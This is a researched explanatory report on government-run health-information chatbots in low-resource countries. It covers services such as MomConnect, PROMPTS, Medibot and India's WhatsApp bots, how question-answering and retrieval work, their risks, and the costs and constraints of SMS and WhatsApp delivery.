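# Government health-information chatbots in low-resource settings

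## What a public health-information chatbot is

A public health-information chatbot is a service, run by a health ministry or on its behalf, that answers health questions people send from their phones by messaging app or text message. The replies come from software, staff, or both. Ministries in Africa and Asia run or test these services, usually with non-profit partners, in low-resource settings, which have few health workers, little money, and often poor connectivity. A typical example is South Africa's MomConnect. *What is MomConnect?*, from the South African National Department of Health, describes it as free messages by SMS or WhatsApp for pregnant women and new mothers, together with an automated chatbot and a text helpdesk where people answer.

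### Why ministries want one

The most obvious reason for using these chatbots is a shortage of health workers. Africa has only 46% of those it needs, according to WHO's *Africa's health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026). Many people also live far from care. In 46.1% of districts across 99 low- and middle-income countries, the average walk to the nearest health facility takes more than two hours, according to modelling in *Estimating geographical access to healthcare services for children unvaccinated against diphtheria* (Tejedor-Garavito, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2026). The share drops to 6.8% with motor transport, but that assumes people have a vehicle and money for fuel. Mobile phones, meanwhile, are fairly common even in low-income countries, where an estimated 57% of people aged ten and over own one, according to ITU (2026), the United Nations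 agency for digital technologies. Foreign funding for health care is also shrinking. It fell by an estimated 12% in 2025 and another 5% in 2026, according to Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026).

The staffing shortage is partly a shortage of money for salaries. WHO also estimates that 943,000 trained health workers in the region had no job in 2024. A ministry that can't afford to hire nurses it has already trained may still be able to afford a messaging service, which partly explains the appeal, although the service can't do physical tasks such as taking blood pressure. Aid cuts make a cheap service more attractive but also threaten the grants that often pay for it.

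### From text messages to language models

MomConnect shows most of the steps. When it began in 2014, it sent one-way text messages with reminders and advice timed to the stage of pregnancy. Women signed up through USSD, the plain-text menus that open on any phone when the user dials a short code (Digital Impact Alliance, 2018). According to IT-Online, the programme added WhatsApp in 2017. Women could then easily write back, and they did. Reach Digital Health is the non-profit that works with the department on MomConnect, and its account, *The Power of Dialogue*, reports that over 1,000 questions a day reached a helpdesk with limited staff to read and answer them.

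A chatbot can spare the staff by offering a fixed set of choices. Malawi's health ministry launched one like this for COVID-19 on WhatsApp on 29 May 2020. Users could report a suspected case, look up vaccination information or see the latest statistics, according to Ngwira, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Acceptability and Usability of a WhatsApp Chatbot for Epidemic Response*. This design allows tight control over what people receive, but a user whose problem isn't among the choices has no suitable option.

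Chatbots then began to let people ask questions in their own words. IDinsight, a data and research non-profit, tried an early version of this on a COVID-19 hotline in 2021. The software looked for the stored question that most closely matched the one asked. MomConnect introduced the feature in 2023, along with an automatic check for urgency. IDinsight then built a new version around large language models, called Ask-a-Question, which its chief data scientist presented in August 2024. By 2025, according to Reach Digital Health, it had handled more than 880,000 questions from South African mothers.

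In MomConnect's version of that last change, the language model only helps to find an existing answer and does not write a new one.

### The basic concepts

A large language model (often just "model" below) is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes replies to messages. It builds each reply piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next. It can therefore give fluent medical advice without looking anything up, but it can also give false advice in the same tone. Researchers call the invented parts hallucinations. Ministries also worry that advice may be correct elsewhere but unsuitable locally, such as a recommendation for a drug that local clinics don't stock.

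The general remedy is grounding, which means basing an answer on a chosen source instead of on what the model learned in training. For a ministry, the natural source is its national guidelines, the approved instructions on prevention, treatment and referral.

To ground an answer, the software first has to find the right passage, and most systems do this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A good embedding model gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings, even when they share no words, as with "My head is pounding" and "severe headache". The software then finds the passages whose lists are closest to that of the user's question, which a computer can calculate quickly.

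Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a writing step to the search. Staff load a collection of documents, and the software cuts them into passages and stores an embedding for each. When a user asks a question, the software computes its embedding, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and gives them to the model along with the question and an instruction to answer from them. The model then writes a new reply. It can still add claims that aren't in the passages, though supplying them usually makes invention less likely.

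The alternative is to stop after the search and send an approved answer, which health staff have written and cleared in advance and which reaches the user unchanged. Ravinutala (2024) argues for this approach on behalf of Ask-a-Question in *Why "Ask A Question"?*. Staff turn their material into short "content cards", and the software returns the five that best fit the question. The software can also provide a model-written summary, but Ravinutala thinks this is too risky for a government health service because an invented reply could kill someone and would erode trust in a platform that millions of women use. The cards are supposed to guarantee "zero hallucinations".

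Approving answers in advance keeps their wording accurate, but the chatbot can still send the wrong answer. Reach Digital Health reports that the system matches questions to stored answers with 83% accuracy, which suggests that about one question in six gets a poor match. Approved answers also can't be adjusted to the person asking.

People often confuse open-source software with open-weight models. Open-source software, such as Ask A Question, is software whose code anyone may read, run and change. An open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma 2, is a model whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and run on their own machines. In *Enhancing Maternal Healthcare*, Zhao and Samey adapted a small version of Gemma 2 to spot urgent messages for MomConnect, partly because messages about pregnancy can be too sensitive to send to an outside company.

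According to IDinsight's *Components*, Ask-a-Question uses a connector that supports many different models, including ones on the operator's own machines. The operator chooses the model, so a service built entirely on open-source software may still send every message to a commercial model abroad.

### One message, stage by stage

Suppose a woman eight months pregnant writes to the chatbot, "I have a bad headache and my face is swollen." Headaches and some swelling are common in pregnancy, but together at this stage they may be signs of pre-eclampsia, a disorder involving high blood pressure that can cause fits and can kill both mother and baby. She needs someone to measure her blood pressure that day. According to figures in *The role of AI in reducing maternal mortality*, a research protocol, high blood pressure in pregnancy accounts for about 12% of maternal deaths.

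Her message first has to leave the phone. Unlike a text message, WhatsApp needs an internet connection, and ITU estimates that only 32% of people in low-income countries are online. If her data has run out, her WhatsApp message won't send. The phone may also belong to someone else. Worldwide, women are 10% less likely than men to own one, according to ITU's *Over four in five people worldwide own a mobile phone* (2025).

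Once the message arrives, the service has to handle its language. PROMPTS, a text-message service for mothers in Kenya, asks each woman when she enrols whether she prefers English or Swahili, and her answer determines which language it sends. But she may not keep to that language when she is frightened and typing fast, and software built to expect one language at a time can fail on a message that mixes the two (code-mixing).

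The next step is urgency detection, which automatically separates messages that may describe an emergency from those that do not. The model that Zhao and Samey trained receives the message together with a list of danger signs. It returns the sign that fits best, a probability that the message matches any of them, and a short reason. The list in their example includes "Bad headache that won't go away" and "Changes to vision", but not a swollen face. A match therefore depends on the headache, and the woman hasn't written that hers won't go away. A good model may well flag her message anyway, but errors are likely in cases like this. When Zhao and Samey reviewed their model's mistakes by hand, they found that several were messages that were ambiguous about urgency, where a human operator would normally make a judgement call.

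Some services ask clarifying questions before deciding how to respond. In an example from Reach Digital Health, the software starts a brief clarifying conversation with a mother who types "pain in my belly", or sends her straight to the helpdesk if it detects urgency. For a woman who reports a headache, a good question would be whether her vision is blurred, though she may not answer if she has lain down.

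If the software doesn't flag her message, it goes on to the search, which uses the embedding of her question to retrieve the nearest cards or passages. The search may well fail by matching each of her symptoms separately. It returns one card on headaches in pregnancy and another on swollen feet, both reassuring and medically sound, while the passage on pre-eclampsia, which uses clinical vocabulary, ranks sixth.

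The chatbot then sends either an approved answer or new text from a model. An approved answer on headaches might mention the danger signs in its last line, after the advice to rest and drink water, and the user may stop reading before she gets there. A model could put the warning first and address her situation directly, but it could also leave the warning out. IDinsight offers an optional automated check for invented content, but that sort of check looks for unsupported statements, so it wouldn't catch a missing warning.

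If the software flags the message, it goes to a person. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* reports that about 86% of messages in PROMPTS receive automated guidance. The rest go to trained clinical staff, who work around the clock and answer high-priority cases within a minute. Few services can promise that, and this stage usually fails because messages get stuck in a queue. A cautious system that flags every headache will flag hers too, but her message will have to wait behind all the others.

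A chatbot may correctly tell a woman who is eight months pregnant and ill to go to a clinic immediately, but she still has to get there. In many districts, that means walking for hours unless someone finds her a car.

Finally, the service keeps a record that staff can use to improve the content. Ask-a-Question has a dashboard that shows them which topics come up and which cards users complain about. Some errors will not appear there, because a woman who gets the wrong card, believes it and stays at home has no reason to complain.

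### Who uses it, and for what

Services for the public and tools for health workers can be very different to evaluate, even when they run on the same model. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes AI Consult, a button in the records system of Penda Health, a private clinic chain in Kenya. When a clinician presses it, the system sends parts of the patient's record to a model, which returns comments on possible diagnoses, tests and gaps in the examination. Health workers need such help, since WHO reports that those in Africa correctly diagnose about 62% of cases and give appropriate treatment in 40% of the cases they diagnose correctly.

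With the patient in the room, the clinician could measure the blood pressure of the woman with the swollen face and ignore a bad suggestion from the software. At home she has only the reply. Results for *AI Consult* are therefore weak evidence about how well a public chatbot works, and the same is true in reverse. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* compares the answers that Nigerian health workers give with and without a model's support. It belongs with the studies of tools for health workers, even though the questions come from patients, because a trained person answers them.

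Health workers and the public can have different opinions of the same chatbot. When Ngwira and colleagues asked 39 people about Malawi's COVID-19 chatbot, health workers rated its acceptability 4.9 out of 5, while members of the public rated it 3.9. The size of the gap doesn't mean much, because the sample was small and hand-picked and the health workers had used the chatbot for far longer. The gap is still a reason not to assume that the public likes a chatbot as much as health workers do.

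The other distinction is between medical guidance and administrative help, such as booking, reminders and paperwork. Announcements tend to mix the two. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI committed $50 million to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics by 2028. *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that at the launch Bill Gates spoke of a free "health advisor" for people in Africa, and also of taking away paperwork and telling patients when to come for appointments. Rwanda's technology minister wanted decision support for the country's more than 60,000 community health workers, local people with short training who give basic care and refer patients to clinics.

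These uses carry very different risks. A booking error usually means a wasted trip, but wrong medical advice can kill someone, so proof that software saves clinics time on forms doesn't show that its advice is safe. A booking system can also give medical advice without anyone intending it to. If the woman with the headache asks for an appointment and the system offers her next Thursday, that offer is in effect advice that she can wait.

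## What governments have put into service

The two largest services of this kind, South Africa's MomConnect and Kenya's PROMPTS, are for pregnant women and new mothers. Most of the services other governments have launched are newer and much smaller. Many also have little to do with medical questions, even when ministers present them as health chatbots.

### Two services for mothers

The South African health department owns and governs MomConnect, which it helped to design. Reach Digital Health is handing the technology over to the department in phases, according to ITU's *MomConnect*, which Reach wrote as its winning entry for a United Nations prize. Like any prize entry, it presents the service favorably, but it has the most recent numbers.

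A health worker normally signs a woman up at her first antenatal visit (a check-up during pregnancy). Women have registered in over 95% of public health facilities, according to the South African National Department of Health. The service is probably so large mainly because women hear about it from someone they already have to see. Signing up also creates a digital record of the pregnancy, which health administrators use to follow trends and allocate resources. Women who never go for antenatal care may need advice most, but they are the least likely to be enrolled.

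Once enrolled, she can get her messages in any of 11 official languages and use symptom checkers, the chatbot and the helpdesk. According to the department's page, the messages end on the child's second birthday, but the prize entry mentions only the first year.

ITU gives the total as more than 5.2 million mothers in 12 years, with over 280,000 active users a month. The total averages roughly 430,000 women a year. If each stayed on the service from her first check-up until her child turned two, about a million would be enrolled at any one time, and about a quarter of them would be active. This estimate is crude, since enrolment has surely varied over the years and the entry doesn't define "active". Still, the monthly figure is a much better guide than the total to how many people the service can help today, though it probably includes many women who read the messages and never ask anything.

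Other countries have started to copy the design. Mozambique's health ministry has a version called AlôVida+, which covers childhood immunisation and maternal health, and Reach planned another for Nigeria in 2026.

Jacaranda Health, a non-profit, built PROMPTS and runs it with the health ministry and the county governments, which manage most public health care in Kenya. The service started as appointment reminders. Women wrote back with questions, as they did in South Africa, and Jacaranda hired nurses to answer them one by one. In NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026), Jay Patel, Jacaranda's director of technology, recalls that fewer than 100 questions a day came in when he joined; the service now receives 15,000 a day.

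The service is for patients of public clinics in 24 of Kenya's 47 counties, and NPR reports an estimated 700,000 users a year. Its software handles a fairly narrow set of questions about pregnancy and newborns. Jacaranda has also taken it to parts of Ghana, Nigeria and Tanzania, where it has had to adapt the answers as well as the language. Patel says a Kenyan answer to a Nigerian question about nutrition would not be taken seriously.

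Women seem to send far more questions to PROMPTS than to MomConnect. At 15,000 questions a day, each PROMPTS user would send about eight a year. Reach counted 880,000 questions to MomConnect's question-answering software by 2025, about as many as PROMPTS now receives in two months. The two organisations may count questions differently, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

Older or less careful accounts give different details. AI4D's *PROMPTS*, an undated profile from a programme on AI for development, describes a WhatsApp service that handles over 5,000 helpdesk messages a day and has reached three million mothers. The message count probably comes from an earlier year. The mention of WhatsApp is harder to explain. Patel told NPR that the service runs entirely by SMS and works on any basic phone, and he is more likely to be right about his own system.

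Makueni County's *PROMPTS* (2024) is a progress report that Jacaranda submitted to the county health department. It covers 32 health facilities, where the service had reached 117,751 mothers since June 2019 and received more than 150,000 questions. Under Kenya's data protection law, a woman has to consent before the messages can start. On average, only 24% of the women whom clinics had enrolled did so, and the rest received no messages. Jacaranda then changed the process so that women consent on the spot. Because of this gap between enrollment and consent, any published total may count women who signed up rather than women who received messages.

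Jacaranda had other problems enrolling women in Makueni. Some clinic staff knew little about the programme, so sign-ups became erratic when better-informed colleagues went on leave. Jacaranda responded by briefing all the health workers. A small share of women had no phone. Jacaranda encourages them to give the number of a husband, relative or friend, which gets the advice to them but also lets the phone's owner read it.

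Use also seems to vary a lot. Mothers in Makueni averaged little more than one question each over five years, while NPR's national figures work out to eight per mother a year. Women may have grown more used to asking since 2024, or mothers in Makueni may ask fewer questions than those elsewhere.

### Tools for health workers

Chatbots for health workers are allowed to answer harder questions than public ones, but they have reached far fewer people. Medibot, in Timor-Leste, lets staff at rural clinics look up nationally approved guidelines over WhatsApp. Its users are mostly junior, with little supervision and no specialist nearby. They can ask about possible diagnoses, treatment, when to refer a patient, dose calculations, drug safety in pregnancy, and alternatives when a drug is out of stock. A ministry would have good reason to keep most of these topics out of a public chatbot.

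Medibot is only partly a government service. It uses government guidelines, but the Equitech Collective runs the pilot with partners. *Lessons learnt from implementing AI for Health in LMICs*, a set of slides by Equitech's managing director, Rajaraman, describes a pilot at four rural sites whose clinics look after 12,000 patients. The slides don't give the number of health workers who use Medibot, which must be much smaller.

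The slides openly describe what went wrong. Equitech chose clinics run by non-governmental organisations over public clinics for its first test, and Rajaraman concludes that public systems need to make room for innovation deliberately. Some sites used the tool much more than others, and Equitech dropped some of them. He explains that a clinic needs a way of overseeing the quality of its care before it will adopt technology to improve it. That seems plausible. If he is right, it will be hard to expand Medibot to clinics without such oversight, which are probably the ones where a junior nurse most needs help. A pilot at selected non-governmental sites also can't show how well Medibot would work in an ordinary public clinic.

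Sumedang Regency, a district in West Java, Indonesia, developed a comparable tool called TehAI with Docquity, a Singapore company that runs a social network for doctors. Staff at the district's community health centres use it to look up information on local priorities such as tuberculosis, stunted growth in children and high blood pressure. Its sources include the health ministry, WHO, scientific journals and the regency itself.

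According to GovInsider's *West Java partners startup to localise GenAI assistant for critical health issues*, the province's general secretary, Herman Suryatman, said that other regencies would adopt TehAI after a successful pilot. The article gives little evidence of that success. It quotes a nurse's comment from Docquity's press release calling the tool invaluable, but doesn't give the number of users, health centres or questions. TehAI was also the company's first project with a government.

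Rwanda has several projects with similar names under way. The one that has reached the most people is a record system for community health workers, which the health ministry developed with the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, the agency that carries out its programmes. It runs on a smartphone and guides the health worker through a fixed series of questions about the patient. UNICEF's *From Piles of Registers to Digital Care* reports that the system grew from a pilot with 600 health workers in five districts to 31,094 in 17 districts. The plan was to have 58,567 in all 30 districts by the end of 2026.

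This system is a substantial achievement, but it is neither a chatbot nor a language model. Its fixed questions limit what a health worker can record. As a result, some serious cases are escalated too slowly and some minor ones are sent to a clinic unnecessarily, according to PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025). In July 2025, PATH, a health non-profit, and its Rwandan partners set out to test whether a language model could do better. The phone recorded the conversation between patient and health worker, and software transcribed it. From the transcript, the model suggested whether to refer the patient, what the illness might be and how to manage it. An expert panel judged the suggestions, but the health workers never saw them. This is a sensible first step because a bad suggestion can't hurt anyone.

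Other announcements sound more advanced. The New Times' *Inside health initiatives that shaped 2025* lists decision-support tools that the government introduced in May 2025 to guide screening, referral and reporting. These could well be the same fixed questions under another name. That month the Rwanda Biomedical Centre (2025) also announced a project to build an AI platform for community health workers, but its main purpose is to train them online and support them remotely.

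On 28 February 2026, Rwanda's health minister handed out "AI-enabled" smartphones to 92 community health workers in Bweyeye, a sector near the border that The New Times (2026) describes as remote and short of facilities and staff. The government intends to give one to each of more than 58,000 workers. Umunota's *AI-powered smartphones rolled out to community health workers* (2026) mentions disease detection and guidance on treatment but doesn't identify the software, so the same description could fit a phone with only the existing record system on it. As part of the same effort, Bweyeye's health centre received a permanent doctor and an ambulance, which will matter more than the phones to a woman in obstructed labour.

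Rwanda is also the starting point for Horizon 1000, a Gates Foundation and OpenAI programme for African clinics. Funding averages $50,000 per clinic, which OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) describes as a mix of cash, technology and technical support. Plans for the tools are still rather vague. OpenAI mentions helping health workers with complicated guidelines and reducing their paperwork, and adds that many people already turn to AI about their own care. Cullinan reported from the launch that Rwanda's technology minister wanted a tool to help community health workers diagnose malaria, which makes up around 70% of their cases.

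A Rwandan health official said in January 2026 that the country would test the technology in more than 50 clinics, according to Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* (2026). When Bill Gates visited six months later, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a list of the projects his foundation pays for there, still described Horizon 1000 by its plans and its 2028 target and gave no number of clinics reached. Some clinics may have started by then, but a programme that aims to reach 1,000 clinics in about three years would presumably have announced the first 50.

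The programme is supposed to move on to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria. In August 2026 the Gates Foundation made two grants in Kenya that would fit this plan. Gates Foundation's *AMREF Health Africa* (2026) records $3.7 million over 35 months to help primary care workers adopt AI tools, and Gates Foundation's *IntelliSOFT Consulting Limited* (2026) records $2 million over 34 months for software that supports decisions and manages patient records. Horizon 1000 does not appear in either record, so the grants should not be counted as its progress. Given the length of the grants, results from Kenya are unlikely before 2029.

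### Booking, insurance and finding a clinic

India launched three government health chatbots on WhatsApp in the summer of 2026, one national, one for a state and one for a city. All three mainly do administrative work.

The national chatbot, Ayushman Sarathi, serves people covered by PM-JAY, the public insurance scheme that pays for hospital treatment for poorer families. Members can check whether the scheme covers them, apply for an insurance card or download it, lock the card, link it to their national identity number (Aadhaar), and file a complaint. The software connects directly to the scheme's records, so it can look up most replies instead of composing them. IANS's *JP Nadda launches Ayushman Sarathi WhatsApp Chatbot, unified Drug Registry* (2026) describes the chatbot as a link between members and the National Health Authority, which runs the scheme. None of the listed services is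 medical, but mistakes could still do harm, because someone wrongly told that he isn't covered may decide not to go to hospital.

Tamil Nadu's Nalam AI books outpatient visits at government hospitals. The user texts "Hi" to a WhatsApp number, registers and receives a ticket, which avoids queuing at the hospital to register. *Tamil Nadu Launches Nalam AI, WhatsApp Healthcare Assistant* (Prakash, 2026) reported on 8 July that the state's health minister had said that Aadhaar is not mandatory and that people could use their ticket at any government hospital in 22 districts. A day later, News Today's *Nalam AI WhatsApp chatbot for easy OP booking in GH* (2026) described only a pilot in the cardiology department of one Chennai hospital. The Pioneer's *CM launches WhatsApp Chatbot for TN hospitals* (2026) then gave the figure of 22 districts for the wider digital platform, Nalam TN, but still called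 it a pilot.

Both versions could be true if patients could get a ticket across the 22 districts but could book a particular time only in cardiology. An expansion in September would fit that reading. Arul (2026), in *RGGGH Gets Major Infra, Tech Boost, Expands Nalam AI Service*, reported that patients could now choose the department, date and time through the chatbot or an app. It was still a booking service. Cardiology was a risky place to start one, because some people who want an appointment there have chest pain and should go to an emergency department instead.

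Mumbai's municipal corporation launched Vaidya AI on 14 August with Fractal Analytics, an Indian technology company. It helps residents find nearby public health facilities and learn which state and national health schemes they qualify for, and it lets them give feedback. It began as a three-month pilot, which would have ended in mid-November. Srivastava (2026), in *Mumbai*, also mentions "assistance at the preliminary treatment stage", without explaining what that involves. This may only mean directing people to the right facility, although the chatbot selects facilities by the type of treatment a person needs, which someone must first determine.

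This kind of work is a sensible place for a government to start, because the right answer usually exists in a database and staff can check it without medical training. For patients who would otherwise lose a day's wages in a queue, a booking service may also be worth more than health advice. But these launches don't show that governments now offer medical guidance by chatbot. The main services of Ayushman Sarathi and Nalam AI don't include any, and the only sign that Vaidya AI offers it is a single unclear phrase.

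### Plans, and a chatbot from the pandemic

Indonesia's health ministry has an app, SATUSEHAT Mobile, that lets people see their outpatient records, search for medicines and get a ticket for free health screening. In December 2025 the ministry said it would add an AI "personal health assistant" in 2026. Azhar (2025), in *Indonesia's citizen health app gets a boost*, describes round-the-clock reminders, advice on healthy habits, and a feature that estimates the calories and protein in a meal from a photograph. Setiaji, the ministry's expert on health technology, hopes to reach people before they fall ill, because many patients come to a clinic only once their symptoms are severe.

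The assistant would therefore be closer to a fitness app than to MomConnect. It mostly starts the conversation itself and uses measurements that users have entered, such as weight and blood pressure. Existing users of the app wouldn't have to enrol separately, but they would need a smartphone and the patience to keep entering data. People with both are probably not the ones who have the most trouble reaching a doctor.

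Malaysia's plans are more ambitious but at an earlier stage. In 2025 its science ministry, MOSTI, invited proposals for a language model trained on the health ministry's data, with funding of about 15 million ringgit (between three and four million US dollars). MOSTI's *Development of Large Language Model (LLM) in the Health Sector* gives the winning team nine months to remove personal details from the data, choose an existing model and train it further, then 12 months to build applications and another 12 to pilot them. A team that began in January 2026 would not finish until autumn 2028.

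The suggested applications include a chatbot that answers the public's medical questions, on the health ministry's website or in people's personal health records. Others would write discharge summaries or assign billing and diagnosis codes. For clinicians, MOSTI wants chatbots that support decisions and follow the national practice guidelines. It doesn't require this of the public chatbot, which is odd, since the public is less able to spot a wrong answer. Training on Malaysian data should make a model more familiar with Malaysian health care, but that alone won't ground its answers in any guideline.

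Reviving Malawi's COVID-19 chatbot for another epidemic should be quicker than building a new one, provided that somebody has maintained the software and the WhatsApp account. The health ministry would have to rewrite the content for the new disease. The health workers whom Ngwira and colleagues asked rated the chatbot highly, so they would probably welcome it back. Members of the public were less enthusiastic, and the service depends on them to report suspected cases.

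### Scale, stage and published figures

The table compares the services on the same points. "Stage" refers to the latest dated account of each one.

| Service | Who owns or runs it | Users and purpose | How people join | Scale and stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MomConnect, South Africa | Health department, with Reach Digital Health | Mothers; health questions | Health worker enrols them at first antenatal visit | National; 280,000 active users a month |
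| PROMPTS, Kenya | Jacaranda Health, with ministry and counties | Mothers; health questions | Clinic enrols them, then they consent | 24 of 47 counties; about 700,000 users a year |
| Medibot, Timor-Leste | Equitech Collective and partners | Rural clinic staff; clinical guidelines | Through participating clinics | Pilot; four sites |
| TehAI, West Java | Sumedang Regency and Docquity | Health-centre staff; clinical information | Through health centres | One regency; more planned |
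| Community record system, Rwanda | Health ministry and Rwanda Biomedical Centre | Community health workers; fixed questions, no chatbot | Through the ministry's rollout | 17 of 30 districts; national by end of 2026 planned |
| Horizon 1000, Africa | Gates Foundation and OpenAI, with governments | Clinics and communities; tools not yet specified | Through selected clinics | Pilot; target of 1,000 clinics by 2028 |
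| Ayushman Sarathi, India | National Health Authority | Insurance members; cards, eligibility, complaints | WhatsApp message | National; launched June 2026 |
| Nalam AI, Tamil Nadu | State health ministry | Patients; outpatient booking | Text "Hi" on WhatsApp | Pilot; reports range from one department to 22 districts |
| Vaidya AI, Mumbai | Municipal corporation and Fractal Analytics | Residents; facilities and health schemes | WhatsApp message | Three-month pilot from August 2026 |
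| SATUSEHAT assistant, Indonesia | Health ministry | App users; reminders and lifestyle advice | Through the existing app | Announced for 2026 |
| Health model, Malaysia | Science and health ministries | Public and health staff; several uses | Not yet decided | Call for proposals, 2025 |
| COVID-19 chatbot, Malawi | Health ministry | Public and health workers; information and case reports | WhatsApp message | Launched May 2020 |

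Only the two maternal services have published figures on how much people use them. Rwanda's figures cover health workers with a phone or a record system, and Medibot's cover the patients its clinics serve, so neither set measures how often anyone consults the software. The launch reports for Ayushman Sarathi and Vaidya AI have no user numbers, which is understandable on the first day. But every message to these chatbots is recorded, so publishing a monthly count would take almost no effort.

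Error figures are even scarcer. Reach has published how accurately MomConnect's software matches questions to answers. For PROMPTS, AI4D reports that 90% of high-risk cases now reach hospital care, but doesn't say whether those cases include women whose messages the software failed to recognise as urgent. The launch reports for TehAI, Ayushman Sarathi and Vaidya AI contain no error figures.

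## Reaching people by text message, WhatsApp, voice and offline phones

In India, just over 80% of men and 71% of women own a mobile phone, but only 49% of men and 26% of women own a smartphone, according to *Leveraging health financing, digital health and self-care approaches to strengthen maternal health* (Ramesh, Warren and colleagues, 2025). A text-message service there could reach about seven women in ten, and a WhatsApp service about one in four. The gap between men and women is also wider for smartphones, at 23 percentage points compared with about ten for mobile phones overall. Smartphone ownership has probably risen since these surveys. Ramesh and colleagues add that it varies between rural and urban areas but don't give figures for each. A service for rural women would probably reach a smaller share of them than the national averages suggest.

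| Channel | What the user needs | Who pays | What it carries | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text message | Any phone and a signal | Service pays for replies; user often pays to ask | Short plain text | People who can't read |
| Dial-code menu (USSD) | Any phone and a signal | Service, if the code is free | Numbered choices | People who can't read, or whose question isn't on the menu |
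| WhatsApp | Smartphone and internet | User pays for data; service pays Meta for some messages | Long text, pictures, voice notes | People with a basic phone or no data |
| Voice call | Any phone and a signal | Whoever places the call | Speech | People with no phone or poor hearing |
| Health worker as go-between | Nothing | Health system | A conversation | People whom no health worker visits |
| Offline app | Recent smartphone with plenty of memory | Whoever buys the phone | Written answers | Most of the public |

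### Text messages

According to South Africa's National Department of Health, a woman can join MomConnect by dialling a free code or sending "join" on WhatsApp, but she needs a facility code from a nurse at a public clinic to finish registering. The text messages come in all 11 official languages, but the WhatsApp messages are in English. A Zulu speaker with a smartphone therefore has to choose between text messages in her own language and WhatsApp, which can carry more content.

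A text message holds only 1,120 bits. Characters in the basic Latin set take up 7 bits each, so 160 fit. Most other scripts, such as those of Hindi and Amharic, need 16 bits per character, so only 70 fit. The network sends a longer answer in parts, and 48 bits of each part hold a label that lets the phone join the parts in the right order. That leaves room for 153 characters per part in the basic set and 67 in the others. An answer of 450 characters, or about 75 English words, therefore takes 3 parts in English (450 ÷ 153 = 2.9) and 7 in Hindi (450 ÷ 67 = 6.7).

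Operators normally charge the sender for every part, so the Hindi answer costs more than twice as much. Language models tend to write far more than 75 words. A 200-word answer has about 1,200 characters, so it needs 8 parts in the basic character set and 18 in most other scripts.

A single character outside the basic set, such as the Yoruba letter ẹ or a curly apostrophe pasted from a word processor, switches the whole message to the 16-bit format. Staff can remove curly apostrophes from approved answers in advance, but if a model writes the replies, the software has to clean up each one before sending it.

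### WhatsApp and its owner

WhatsApp can carry long answers, pictures and recorded speech, and the user pays only for data. But the ministry has to follow rules that one company, Meta, writes and can change without notice. Meta's *WhatsApp Business Messaging Policy* allows government bodies to use the business platform only through an intermediary company, called a Solution Provider. Meta can also limit or remove an account that gets a lot of negative feedback from users.

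The WhatsApp rule that most affects daily work is the 24-hour window. The service can reply freely for 24 hours after a user's latest message. After that, it can send only templates, which are fixed messages that Meta has approved beforehand. If a woman asks a question on Saturday and the helpdesk nurse doesn't get to it until Monday, the nurse can't answer it directly. She has to send a template asking the woman to write again, and the woman may not. Appointment reminders also have to be templates, because the service starts the conversation.

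Replies inside the window were free from November 2024 until 1 October 2026. Meta now allows each phone number 1,000 free replies a month and charges for the rest, according to its *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform*. That would cover one reply each for only 1,000 of MomConnect's 280,000 monthly users. But Meta has exempted eligible government bodies and non-profits, including those in public health, from these charges until 31 December 2027. The exemption covers ordinary replies but not templates, so reminders still cost money.

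The charges are low even without the exemption. Kanchwala (2026), in *WhatsApp To Start Charging For Messages From October 1*, gives a rate of about 0.115 rupees per reply in India, so a million replies would cost 115,000 rupees, or a little over 1,000 US dollars. Running the model is likely to cost more. Meta estimates about 2 cents per message for a simpler model from another company and about 9 cents for a more complex one, but Meta sells a competing product, so it has a reason to estimate high.

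A missing payment method could do more damage than the charges. If an account has to pay and has no payment method on file, Meta stops delivering its replies after the first 1,000. If a ministry's exemption ended before anyone had added a payment method, users of a busy chatbot could stop getting replies on the first day of the month.

### Meta's ban on AI assistants

New terms that took effect on 15 January 2026 bar "AI Providers" from offering general-purpose assistants through WhatsApp's business platform. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, quotes the terms as covering developers of language models and similar technologies when these are the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality" on offer. Deccan Herald quotes a fuller version of the clause, which lets Meta decide at its "sole discretion" which technologies count and whether they are the primary functionality.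 ChatGPT and Perplexity were among the assistants affected.

WhatsApp's ban on third-party AI assistants almost certainly doesn't cover a ministry's health service. Health ministries don't develop language models, and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, expressly permits governments to use the platform. Its pricing rules also allow another company's AI to produce ordinary replies. Meta says the ban doesn't affect businesses that use AI for defined functions such as customer support, according to Digital Watch's *Meta changes WhatsApp terms to block third-party AI assistants*. Answering questions about pregnancy for a health department seems much closer to customer support than to offering a general assistant like ChatGPT.

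Some designs are still safer than others. MomConnect sends reminders, takes complaints about clinics and returns approved answers, so its language model is clearly a minor part of the service. A chatbot that is little more than a language model told to discuss health is more likely to fall under the ban, especially if it also helps with unrelated tasks such as homework. An account in a technology company's name could also be a problem, because the ban applies to AI providers that use the platform "directly or indirectly". Meta's messaging policy separately excludes "exclusive government service providers", a phrase Meta does not explain but which might cover a contractor that works only for governments. A ministry can easily reduce these risks by keeping the account in its own name and limiting the chatbot to health questions.

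Other WhatsApp terms clearly apply to ministries. Meta requires a service that automates its replies to offer a prompt and clear way to get further help, but it accepts an email address, which would not get urgent help to a woman with signs of pre-eclampsia. Meta also forbids sending health information over WhatsApp where national rules require a more secure system, so a ministry has to check its own country's law first.

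The restriction on data may matter more in the long run. PPC Land reports that a service may use its WhatsApp data to adapt a model for its own exclusive use, but may not let anyone use the data, even anonymized, to train other models. Real questions from mothers in Hausa or Swahili would help improve models in those languages, but a ministry that collected them over WhatsApp couldn't share them for that purpose. Meta's restriction doesn't apply to questions sent by text message.

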